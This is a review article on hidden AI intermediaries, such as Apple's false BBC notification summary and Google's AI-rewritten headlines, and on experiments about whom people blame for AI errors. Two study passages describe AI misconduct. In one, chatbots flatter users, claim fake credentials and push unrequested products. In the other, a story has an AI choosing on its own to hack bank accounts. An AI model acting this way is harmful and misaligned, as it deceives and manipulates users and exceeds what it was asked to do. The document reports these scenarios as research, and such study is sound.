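# Invisible AI intermediaries and how people attribute responsibility for their outputs

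## What is an invisible AI intermediary?

An invisible AI intermediary is an AI component that shapes content on its way from a source to a reader without at least one of them knowing. It may write, shorten, reword, translate or filter the content. It is usually part of a tool that people already use for something else, such as an email program, a search page or a phone's lock screen. Its output usually appears under the name of a person or organisation that did not choose the words, and when the output is wrong, that name is often the only information the reader has about where it came from. Between them, researchers in moral psychology, human factors, philosophy and law have studied whom people blame for such errors, who could have caught them, and who has to pay for them.

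### The BBC alert

In December 2024 some iPhone users saw a notification from BBC News that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was alive, in custody over the murder of Brian Thompson, an American health insurance executive, and the BBC had published no such story. The words came from Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that had reached British iPhones that week. One of these features groups an app's notifications and condenses them into a single line. The rest of the line, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. Three weeks earlier the same feature had turned a New York Times report about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

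In this case, the BBC journalists who wrote the original alerts were the source, Apple's summariser was the AI layer, and the iPhone user was the recipient. The BBC was also the named source, meaning the person or organisation under whose name the output appears, regardless of who or what worded it. Apple was both the provider, which builds or supplies the AI component, and the deployer, which uses it in its own service or workplace. In other cases, these are different organisations. When a hospital buys a program that drafts doctors' letters, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

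The software developer Simon Willison understood the summaries to come from a small language model running on the phone itself (Willison, 2024). If that is right, nobody at Apple or the BBC could have read the false sentence before the recipient did. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* noted that the feature was on by default, so most recipients had not sought it out.

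The BBC complained, saying that audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name". Apple did not reply until January 2025, when it promised to make the role of AI clearer. Critics thought this was not enough, and more errors followed, including one involving the Washington Post. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported that Apple then suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put those for other apps in italics.

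The suspension lasted until the next major version of the software. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported that, in the new design, users choose whether to have news summaries, and each one appears in italics with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". The set-up screen also warns in red that "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information" (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). The finished iOS 26 kept the feature (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*).

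These changes help the recipient, but as reported, none of them lets the BBC see or correct the summaries an iPhone generates from its alerts.

### Three kinds of invisibility

An AI intermediary can be hidden from the recipient alone. For example, a manager might ask a chatbot to draft a reference for a former employee, then sign and send it without telling the recipient about the chatbot. In such cases, the named source can at least read the text before it goes out.

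An AI intermediary can also be hidden from the named source alone. This is roughly the case under iOS 26, where the reader sees the italics and the notice but the BBC's editors do not see the sentence. A browser that translates a web page at the reader's request works the same way. The reader has reason to be wary but would have to open the original to find a mistake, and someone relying on a translation may not be able to read it.

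In other cases, neither of them knows. This was true of a reader who took the Mangione alert for the BBC's own wording, and of the BBC until it learned of the false alert. Nobody then has a particular reason to check, so the error comes to light only if somebody who knows better sees it and speaks up.

These categories are less distinct than they look because knowledge comes in degrees. In December 2024, Apple marked its grouped notifications with an icon, but a recipient who saw the icon and did not know what it meant was no better informed than one who saw nothing. The BBC, which sent some of the original alerts, soon knew that iPhones were summarising them, but it could not know what any given phone was displaying. Catching an error depends on knowledge about the particular output.

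### Google's replacement headlines

A named source may also know about the AI but have no say over it. Google Discover is a feed of articles on Android phones and in the Google app. In December 2025, reporters at The Verge, a US technology site, found that Google was replacing publishers' headlines there with very short AI-written ones, in what Google called a "small UI experiment". Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) collected examples. An Ars Technica story that gave no price for a games console appeared as "Steam Machine price revealed". A PC Gamer article about a trick in the video game Baldur's Gate 3 became "BG3 players exploit children". The new headlines had no visible label identifying them as AI-written or as added by Google.

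By January 2026 Google was calling the AI-generated titles in Google Discover a feature because it "performs well for user satisfaction". Google also said that they were not rewritten headlines, and that each one introduces an overview of a topic covered by several sites. 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a 'feature' because they 'perform well'* gave the full statement and pointed out that the notice about AI was behind a "See more" button. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) countered that the titles look like headlines and often link to a single story. One of them, "US reverses foreign drone ban", promoted a PCMag article that had reported the opposite. Google's description may be accurate about how its system builds the titles, but a reader who sees a title above one outlet's story will probably assume that the outlet wrote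 it.

In March 2026, Google Search was showing some news articles under AI-written headlines. Gruber (2026) quoted The Verge's Sean Hollister, whose colleagues had found headlines they didn't write on their articles, "without any indication that Google replaced the words we chose". One of the articles reported that an AI tool marketed for cheating on everything didn't help with cheating at all. Google replaced its headline with "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which reads like a product listing. 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI* describes another case, in which "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again".

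Google has altered titles in search results for years. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search* cited an analysis of more than 80,000 page titles in which Google had changed 61%, and a follow-up that put the figure at 76%. Those older systems follow rules and pick from existing text, such as the page's own title, its main heading or the text of links to it. The Copilot headline, however, used a phrase that appears nowhere in the article. This seems to be the important difference for attributing responsibility, because a person wrote even a badly chosen extract, but a generated title can contain a claim that no person has ever made. Publishers had no setting to refuse the new titles and no tool to detect them, so editors had to check by searching for their own site's stories.

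Google does not appear to have expanded the search test. It told The Verge that the test was small and narrow, and that any launch would not use a generative model. *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (heise online, 2026) reports that a search from Germany on 22 March returned two of the affected articles with their original headlines, though Google may have limited the test to certain regions or users. In April Google told CJR that it had no plans to roll the feature out but would run similar experiments in future.

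By June 2026, Google had begun replacing some publishers' links in the British Discover feed with AI-written posts. Tobitt (2026) described one such post in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*. It grouped 14 outlets' stories about Jennifer Lopez under a summary that did not fit all of them. Sharma (2026) reported in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* that in September Google was testing a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview instead of the publisher's page.

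Publishers have since gained some control, at least in Britain. On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Google had until 3 December to comply, with three more months for controls over single pages (CMA, *Publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a setting that removes a site from AI Overviews, including those in Discover, but the site also loses the traffic they bring. The announcement does not mention rewritten titles in ordinary search results. In October, Google began telling site owners to fact-check AI content, including titles, by hand before publishing it (Southern, *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*,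 2026), though no publisher had been able to do this for the titles Google generated.

### Other common forms

Readers trying to trace an error in a summary or rewritten headline can compare it with the original. In principle, they can do the same with a translation. The German technology site heise online publishes English versions of its articles with a footer saying that they were translated "with technical assistance" and reviewed by editors. Some readers will take that to mean AI, and others will not think about it.

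With suggested replies, the user writes no original that could be compared with the message sent. Gmail, for example, offers short ready-made answers beneath an incoming message. The user taps one, and it reaches the recipient as the user's own words. The user chose to send it, but may have given it less thought than the recipient supposes.

Filtering errors are even harder to notice because a message is missing and there is no false text to reveal the mistake. When a spam filter diverts a job offer, the employer believes the message arrived, while the applicant believes nobody wrote.

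Agents do more than other AI intermediaries because they act as well as write. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, and some agents can send email or buy things through accounts that the user connects. For example, if someone tells an agent to move a dental appointment, the agent can email the dentist from the user's own account. Unless the message mentions the agent, the dentist has no reason to suspect that one was involved, and the user may not have read the message.

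A chatbot becomes an invisible intermediary when a person pastes its answer into a letter and signs it. Knowingly consulting a chatbot is not enough to make it one, however bad its answers are.

### What "responsible" can mean

Asked who was responsible for the Mangione alert, two people can give different answers without disagreeing, because the word covers at least four things.

Responsibility can mean having caused the outcome. Apple's model produced the false sentence, Apple's engineers built and released the model, and the BBC's journalists supplied the alerts that it garbled, so all of them contributed to the outcome. Causing something is a matter of fact, and software can do it just as a person can.

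On most accounts, a person who contributed to an outcome deserves blame for it only if they also knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have acted differently. The BBC contributed to the alert but did nothing wrong. Apple is a better candidate for blame, since AI developers knew well before December 2024 that language models can produce false statements.

A person can also be responsible in the sense of having a duty to prevent the harm. This duty exists before anything goes wrong and usually comes with a role. For example, an editor is responsible for what the newspaper prints, and a pharmacist for what goes into the bottle. A hidden intermediary can leave one party with the duty and another with the means of carrying it out. The BBC regards itself as answerable for notifications in its name, but only Apple could change or withdraw the summaries. Apple's later instruction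 to "verify information" passes some of the work of checking them to the reader.

Finally, liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. It can fall on someone who deserves no blame, as when an employer must pay for damage caused by an employee's careless driving on the job.

Attribution is a person's judgment, which can be mistaken, of who or what caused an outcome and who is responsible for it. heise online asserted that readers usually blame the outlet behind an article when its Discover text is wrong. The claim is plausible, but heise online gave no data for it. Surveys on AI errors in news have since tested versions of it.

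Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted letter after a glance may be showing it. An iPhone user who believed the Mangione alert probably was not, because they were trusting the BBC and did not know the alert was automated output.

A label is a notice to the recipient that AI made or altered the content. Apple's icon and italics and Google's line behind the "See more" button are all labels, but some are easier to notice and understand than others. A provenance record is stored data on which person or system produced each part of an output, whether or not recipients ever see it. For a notification summary, it might include the publisher's original alerts, the generated line, the model version and the time. Without such a record, anyone investigating an output has to rely on whatever a recipient saved.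 The public evidence for the "Netanyahu arrested" summary was a screenshot that a journalist had posted on Bluesky, a social network, and BBC News could not independently verify it.

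## Do people notice the AI, and whom do they blame when they do not?

People can blame an AI component, or the company that built it, only if they know or suspect it was there. Many people use AI products without thinking of them as AI, and most readers who try to identify AI-written text do little better than guess. Researchers have less evidence on blame itself. In the clearest early study, people who did not know about an algorithm attributed its effects to the actions of someone visible, sometimes themselves.

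### Awareness of AI in everyday products

Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that backs projects on the effects of new technology, surveyed 3,975 American adults in November and December 2024. They asked whether people had used an AI-enabled product in the past week and, separately, which of six common kinds of product they had used: navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping sites and social media (Axios, *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows*, 2025). While 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product, 99% had used at least one of the six (Gallup, 2025).

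News outlets often quoted another figure, 64%, but disagreed about its meaning. Jones (2025), in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*, gave it as the share of people who used AI without realising it. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025) gave it as the share who said they had used AI. Jones's reading is correct, because although the number does not appear in Gallup's release, the release describes "almost two-thirds" of Americans as unaware, and 64% is what remains after the 36% who said they had used AI.

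"Unaware" may still be too strong. Ellyn Maese of Gallup told Axios that people are confused about where ordinary computer programs end and AI begins. According to Jones, most respondents recognised that assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer recognised it in weather apps, maps and streaming services. Someone who knows that software chose their route but doesn't call it AI would still blame the software for a wrong turning, so the 64% is not an estimate of how many people would blame the wrong party. Pew Research Center's earlier survey, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, found that at least half of Americans were aware of common uses of AI, though fewer could identify its role in all six examples.

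*The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) examined how often people mention AI unprompted in about 1.48 million reviews of 422 popular phone apps. AI features were present in 47.4% of the apps, but only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. Kraishan concluded that users are often unaware of AI features. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because more than half of the apps had no known AI features to mention, and reviewers who know about an AI feature may choose to write about something else, such as adverts.

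### Undisclosed AI in American newspapers

Readers who know that news sites use AI still don't know whether AI wrote a particular article, and newspapers rarely tell them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, labelled about 9% of the articles as AI-generated or as a mixture of AI and human writing. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI.

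Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, against 1.7% at larger ones. It also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, and the researchers suspect that local bilingual outlets rely more on translation and other automation. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces were about six times as likely as other articles to contain AI text. Guest contributors wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, so the newspapers may have been as unaware of the AI text as their readers.

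All of this depends on the detector, Pangram, whose builders are among the paper's co-authors. But a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88% of 1,000 test articles. Pangram also flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, so false alarms seem to be rare. A "mixed" label is less informative, since it doesn't show whether the AI polished a reporter's paragraph or invented it.

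Undisclosed use matters more because editors miss some of the mistakes. The researchers checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written. Part of the difference may be due to staffing, because small papers use AI the most and probably also have the fewest editors.

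An article in the Calexico Chronicle, a local paper in California, shows how AI text can go unnoticed by reporters too. Pangram classified the article as human-written but flagged one quotation as AI-generated, in which a speaker welcomed a grant for shade and greenery at local schools. Russell and colleagues think somebody probably gave the reporter a prewritten quotation. Readers would assume a person had said it, and the reporter may have assumed so too.

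### Can readers tell?

Disclosure would matter less if readers could recognise AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants in total, found no convincing evidence that people could do better than chance. Six studies, with 916 participants, found that they could. People did best with voices and worst with text. In a study of translations from English into Arabic, 20 university language instructors recognised the machine translations only about 28% of the time and usually mistook them for human work.

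Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 participants to rate fragments of news text on a scale from certainly machine-written to certainly human-written. The average rating for text from each of the six language models fell near the middle. This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which left very few human ones for comparison. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile, since it reports 2,318 judgments in total but at least five per participant, which would come to more than 5,000. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026.

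Some readers are far better than others at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge non-fiction articles, half of them AI-generated. Four people who never used language models, or never used them for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about half of the human ones, though they were confident in their answers. Five others, who often wrote or edited with language models, judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about one. Individually they were less reliable, and one of them missed every article that the researchers had instructed the model to make sound more human.

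That skill may still work on text from newer models. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader judged 120 introductions to scientific papers, half of them generated by Claude, and was right about 108. But this was only one reader, and few people read a headline or an email so carefully. Ramos's review may also understate what skilled readers can do, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters rather than the number of judgments. As a result, two assessors who had identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy did not count as clearly better than chance.

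In nearly all of these studies, the participants knew they were looking for AI, but people who receive hidden AI output have no such warning. In one small study in Ramos's review, 21 women held text conversations with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot identified their partner correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. With so few participants the exact figures mean little, but the direction of the difference is unsurprising, since people seldom look for something they have no reason to think is there.

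People can also suspect AI wrongly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined Amazon reviews that claim books were AI-written, but left open whether the reviewers were right. As more people learn that undisclosed AI is common, they will probably accuse more writers of using AI when they did not.

### How people arrive at blame

The psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed the path model to explain how people come to blame someone for a bad event. They set it out most fully in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). According to the model, people ask a series of questions in a fixed order, because each question makes sense only after they have answered the one before.

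The process begins when someone notices an event that breaks a norm. Suppose a reader taps the headline "Steam Machine price revealed", which Google's AI put on an Ars Technica story, and finds no price in the article.

The reader first asks what caused the event, and in particular whether an agent did. If none did, there is nobody to blame and the later questions do not arise. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) wrote in an earlier account that "intentionality is irrelevant if no agent caused the event".

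If there was an agent, the reader asks whether it acted intentionally and, if so, why. The reader blames it least if its reasons were good and most if they were bad. A website that deliberately misleads its readers to get clicks would receive nearly the maximum blame.

If the agent did not act intentionally, the reader asks whether it should have prevented the event, and then whether it could have. An editor with a duty to check headlines deserves blame for carelessness if they had time to check this one, but much less blame if they had no means of checking it.

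When an AI intermediary is hidden, readers don't consider it as a possible cause of an error. A reader who sees Ars Technica's name on a headline assumes that somebody there wrote it. The reader then reasonably concludes that the site was dishonest or careless, since its editors have a duty to get headlines right and could have read this one before publishing it. In fact, the editors had never seen it. Google, whose AI wrote the headline, could have prevented the error, but readers don't consider Google either, because they have no reason to ask who else might have written the headline.

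Malle and colleagues built the model to explain how people blame those who break norms, so extending it to hidden AI is an inference. That inference fits the abstract of their paper *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, which also presents the path model and states that communities expect people to support accusations with evidence. A name above a headline is evidence that anybody can point to. It is harder for the outlet to show that a machine it does not control wrote the words, unless somebody saved a copy of the output or a provenance record exists.

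In *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, Niemi and Young (2014) described cases that may be exceptions to standard models of blame. Observers who hold a victim responsible seem to be doing something other than looking for whoever broke the norm. In the studies below, some people similarly blamed themselves for what a system had done to them.

### Facebook's missing posts

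Facebook's News Feed has long used an algorithm to choose which friends' posts each user sees. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, about this algorithm. They chose participants who roughly matched the American population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. All but one used Facebook at least daily.

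To find out who knew about the algorithm without revealing that it existed, the researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story that all her friends could see, and then asked whether it would appear in their own feeds. Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed, and believed it showed everything their friends posted. When they missed something, they thought it was because they had scrolled too quickly or not visited often enough.

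Next, the researchers showed each participant two columns. One contained everything the participant's friends had posted over up to a week, and the other contained only what Facebook had put in the feed. Another screen sorted friends by how often their posts had appeared in the feed. Several participants realised that they had been wrong about people they knew. Seven had assumed that the friends missing from their feeds did not post. One had thought that a friend with family troubles had closed her account. Others had concluded that a friend was hiding posts from them because the two of them were not close, and the paper's title comes from one of these remarks.

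The path model predicts this pattern. The participants noticed a friend's silence, looked for whoever was responsible, and settled on the friend. Facebook's name was on every page, but the participants thought it passed on whatever people posted. A company can therefore avoid being held responsible even when people know it is there, as long as they don't know what it is doing to the content.

The 15 participants who knew about the algorithm had mostly worked it out for themselves. Some had noticed that certain friends appeared far more often than others, and some had reasoned that several hundred friends must produce more posts than anyone could read. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they mentioned that Facebook shows managers how many people each post has reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no detectable difference to whether participants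 knew. Seeing the algorithm's output for years had not by itself revealed that it existed, and the same may well be true of people who receive AI summaries and AI-written emails every day.

Many participants were surprised or angry at first, but 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filtering during the session. Thirty replied to a follow-up email two to six months later, and 24 of them were at least as satisfied with the feed as they had been before the study. After learning about the algorithm, one participant blamed friends less when a post got little response, writing that it now felt "less personal" because Facebook might not have shown the post to many people.

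The study by Eslami and colleagues had no control group and relied on participants' accounts of their own behaviour. The algorithm selected posts but did not write any. The 62.5% figure should not be applied to today's users, who have lived through a decade of public argument about social media feeds. But the interviews do show that people make this kind of mistake, and that it can affect what they believe about their friends and family.

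### Blame when people know about the AI

In 2025, the BBC and the polling company Ipsos studied reactions to errors in AI-generated answers about the news through a survey of 2,000 British adults and six workshops. Of the respondents, 20% blamed the AI technology, 18% the companies that provide it, and 13% the news outlet that the answer cited, though the split changed with the type of error. By contrast, heise online claims that readers usually blame the outlet.

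These respondents knew that an AI had produced the answer, yet the cited outlet still received some of the blame, and not much less than the AI company did. This gives heise online's claim limited support, since more people blamed the AI or its provider than blamed the outlet. The study cannot show what happens when readers do not know about the AI. On the path model, the blame that went to the technology and its providers would then have to go elsewhere, most obviously to the outlet. Some readers might instead blame an individual journalist or dismiss the error. Finding out would take an experiment that varies what people know about the AI's part in the error.

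Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a separate 2025 report on British attitudes to AI in the media, found that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern its use. They still held media brands directly responsible.

People can also know they are dealing with an AI and miss what it is doing. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied manipulative chatbot behaviour such as excessive flattery, fake credentials and unrequested product recommendations. They showed 34 participants 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral version of a chatbot's reply, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. All the participants knew they were reading a chatbot's words, so only the manipulation was hidden.

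Participants who noticed the manipulation and saw it as deceptive often blamed deliberate design choices. Those who missed it or thought it was normal more often blamed the model or the user. In the scenario where a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 29 of the 34 participants noticed something wrong, and 22 held the company responsible. Only half noticed the excessive flattery, and in that scenario six blamed the user, much as the Facebook users had blamed themselves for scrolling too fast. One participant said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

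This interview study had a small, mostly young sample, and its scenarios differed in many ways besides how easy the manipulation was to spot. People may blame a company for fake credentials because lying about a licence is worse than flattery, whether or not they notice either one. The paper's recognition figures are also inconsistent. It reports that participants recognised the manipulation in 83% of cases, but also that they recognised an average of about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, which would be 68%. The link between noticing and blaming the company is plausible, but Shi and colleagues did not isolate it from the other differences between scenarios.

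### Two incidents from 2025

In July 2025 the office of Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada, the state's main language, saying that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Meta's automatic translation turned this into an English announcement that Siddaramaiah himself had died. The announcement appeared on his own account, about the most authoritative source an English reader could have.

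Siddaramaiah complained publicly, and his office asked Meta to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it was more reliable. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. The chief minister's staff were able to blame the right company because they knew what they had written and could compare it with the English. A reader who knew no Kannada and then saw Siddaramaiah alive on television would have had more reason to suspect a careless press officer or a hacker than a translation system.

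A month later, YouTube confirmed that it had been using machine learning to sharpen some creators' Shorts (short vertical videos) without telling them. The musician Rick Beato had noticed that his hair looked odd in one of his videos, and wondered at first whether he was imagining it. Rhett Shull, another musician with a YouTube channel, objected that the processing made his videos look AI-generated and misrepresented him to his audience. YouTube replied that it was not using generative AI and compared the process to what a modern smartphone does when it records a video. It later said it was working on an opt-out for creators.

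Viewers who did not notice the AI would have thought the strange skin and hair were Beato's own. Others might have recognised that AI was involved but wrongly concluded that Beato or Shull had used it, because nothing on the screen indicated that YouTube had altered the video after the upload.

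## How does blame move once the AI is visible?

When people know an AI took part in something that went wrong, many partly blame the AI, and they often blame the humans involved less. Some experiments seem to have found the reverse, that people hold a human more responsible when an AI was involved. The results differ mostly because the experiments compared the AI with different things. An AI's involvement seems to reduce the blame on the people around it, but usually by less than another person's involvement would.

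### Suggested replies in a failed conversation

In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) tested how AI-suggested replies affect blame between two people exchanging messages. In their study, 113 students at an American university each messaged a stranger by phone. Some used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, a now discontinued app that offered AI-written replies for the user to tap.

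After five minutes of small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The stranger was secretly working for the researchers and followed a script. In some conversations the stranger went along with the student's choices, and in others kept objecting until time ran out. The students then divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages.

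Hohenstein and Jung analysed 98 of the conversations, leaving out 15 whose wording was unusual for their group. In the failed conversations, students using WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, while those using Allo gave theirs 64.0%. They gave themselves similar shares, 16.5% with WhatsApp and 20.1% with Allo. In the successful conversations, students using either app gave their partner about 48%.

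The researchers had predicted that an uncooperative partner would get more of the blame in Allo, but they concluded that the AI had served as a moral crumple zone. Madeleine Clare Elish coined that term for a human who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. In this experiment, the AI instead absorbed blame for a human.

The result is weaker than it looks, because only the Allo users could assign a share to the AI. WhatsApp users had to split 100% between two people. Allo users gave 64.0% to their partner and 20.1% to themselves, so about 15.8% must have gone to the AI, which left less to divide between the two people. Removing the AI's share and scaling the rest back up to 100% raises the partner's share to roughly 76%. The gap between the apps then shrinks from 19.5 points to about 7, which could easily be chance with only 24 failed conversations per app.

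The AI's average share of the blame fell from 15.8% to 7.5% when Hohenstein and Jung dropped the highest and lowest fifths of the answers. A few students seem to have blamed it heavily, while most gave it little or nothing.

The partner never used a suggested reply, so any blame placed on the AI was mistaken. The instructions had told Allo users that the AI would offer them replies, and the app did not show which of the partner's messages came from the AI. Some students may have suspected that the AI had suggested their partner's rude messages. If so, people who know that AI writes some of the messages they receive may excuse a colleague for an unpleasant email that the colleague wrote without help.

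The apps differed in other ways too. Allo users trusted their partner more even after successful conversations, when they gave the AI no significant share of responsibility. Hohenstein and Jung suspect that Allo's mostly cheerful suggestions put students in a friendlier mood. That mood could also explain some of the leniency after a failure.

### Car warnings with and without AI

In a later experiment, reported in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. They rated the driver and the AI on separate 200-point scales, which avoided the problem of the fixed 100% because rating one higher did not require rating the other lower. The stories varied in whether the system was active and whether the car crashed.

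After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible, and the AI 47 points more responsible, when the AI had been active than when it had been inactive. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the active AI. It made no difference whether the AI spoke or only made the steering wheel vibrate, which suggests that people do not need to hear a humanlike voice to hold a machine responsible.

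The pattern changed when the driver avoided the crash. Participants then rated an active AI 137 points more responsible than an inactive one, and about as responsible as the driver. They rated an active AI 86 points more responsible when the outcome was good than when it was bad.

Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other people the crash stories with an ordinary warning system in place of the AI. Participants held this system no more responsible when it was active than when it was not, and if anything slightly less. The researchers concluded that people assign a warning system a share of the responsibility only if it uses AI.

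Their evidence supports this for the device but is less clear for the driver. The driver's rating was 17 points lower when the ordinary system was active. Longin and colleagues treat that difference as non-significant, although their confidence interval of about 6 to 29 points excludes zero. The 17-point fall is also not very different from the 28-point fall, and the two figures come from separate studies. Any active warning system may lower the driver's rating to some extent, whether or not it uses AI.

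Participants strongly agreed that the AI was a tool, just as they did for the ordinary device. They held it partly responsible anyway.

### An AI colleague in place of a human one

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reported what looks like the opposite effect. In four experiments, a total of 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. The story didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

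In the first experiment, participants imagined that they were on the team and that an audit had found the team responsible after complaints of discriminatory lending. Those with an AI teammate assigned themselves 47.8 points of responsibility, compared with 40.8 for those with a human teammate, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The effect was larger in the other experiments, at 0.40 to 0.71 standard deviations. When the team had falsified customers' financial information, participants gave the human employee about 65 points when the teammate was an AI and 51 when it was a human. The figures were similar when the team had only mixed up file numbers, which made extra work for another department. Participants shifted responsibility to the human whether they imagined themselves on the team or judged somebody called Jo.

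Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, meaning how free an agent seems to make its own decisions. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague. In the second experiment, the AI raised the human's share by 12 points, and the difference in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of them in the statistical analysis. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit the blame they had already assigned. An experiment that varied the AI's autonomy directly would be a better test.

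These results don't contradict those of Hohenstein and Jung, because the slider divides responsibility between the human and the teammate. The experiments therefore show that an AI teammate gets less responsibility than a human teammate would. They had no condition in which the person worked alone, so they can't show whether adding an AI increases anyone's blame. In the first experiment, participants with an AI teammate even assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

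The difference matters for someone who signs text that an AI drafted. Suppose a doctor sends a patient a letter with a wrong dose. If the patient learns that an AI drafted the letter, they will probably blame the doctor less than if they thought the doctor had written every word, but more than if they thought a junior colleague had drafted it. This is an inference from stories about bank loans, and the researchers did not preregister any of the four experiments.

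### Who chose the harmful act?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In their story, a man uses a popular AI system, which then hacks into hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

Blame depended heavily on Brown's instructions. When he only asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided to hack, participants gave the AI 73.7 points of blame and Brown 49.7. When he told it to break into the bank's accounts, they gave the AI 47.4 and Brown 86.7. In another version, the AI chose both the goal and the method, but participants blamed it no more than when it chose only the method.

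Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to generate money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown got 93.9 points, about 20 more than the AI got for making the same choice. This agrees with the loan experiments, where an AI also drew less blame than a human in the same position.

Another study added the AI's developer, who had failed to run adequate security tests. Participants blamed the developer most, at 82.2 points. In the version where Brown had only asked for money, his blame was 36.4 points, down from 49.7 without the developer. The AI's blame was 68.5, not significantly lower than without the developer. Carro and Lagnado conclude that the presence of a developer reduces the responsibility people attribute to the human user but leaves the AI's unchanged.

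The evidence for that contrast is thin. The fall in Brown's blame was only just significant (p = .044), and it did not differ significantly from the fall in the AI's blame. The researchers also compared groups recruited for separate studies, with average ages of about 38 and 46. Unlike the earlier story, the new one had Brown leave the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. That should have made him look worse, so the developer's real effect on his blame may be larger than the measured fall.

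Adding a developer did not reduce Brown's blame in the same way when he had ordered the hack. Brown still got 87.5 points, even though the developer had known about the danger and released the system anyway. People may be much less willing to spread blame among several parties for a deliberate crime than for carelessness.

The last study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out, without adding a new wrongdoer. Brown's blame for asking for money was 28.2 points, even lower than when the story included the developer. Participants could give every party 100 points, so blaming others more did not require them to blame Brown less. People seem to blame any one person less when a story names more causes, although this comparison too was between groups from separate studies.

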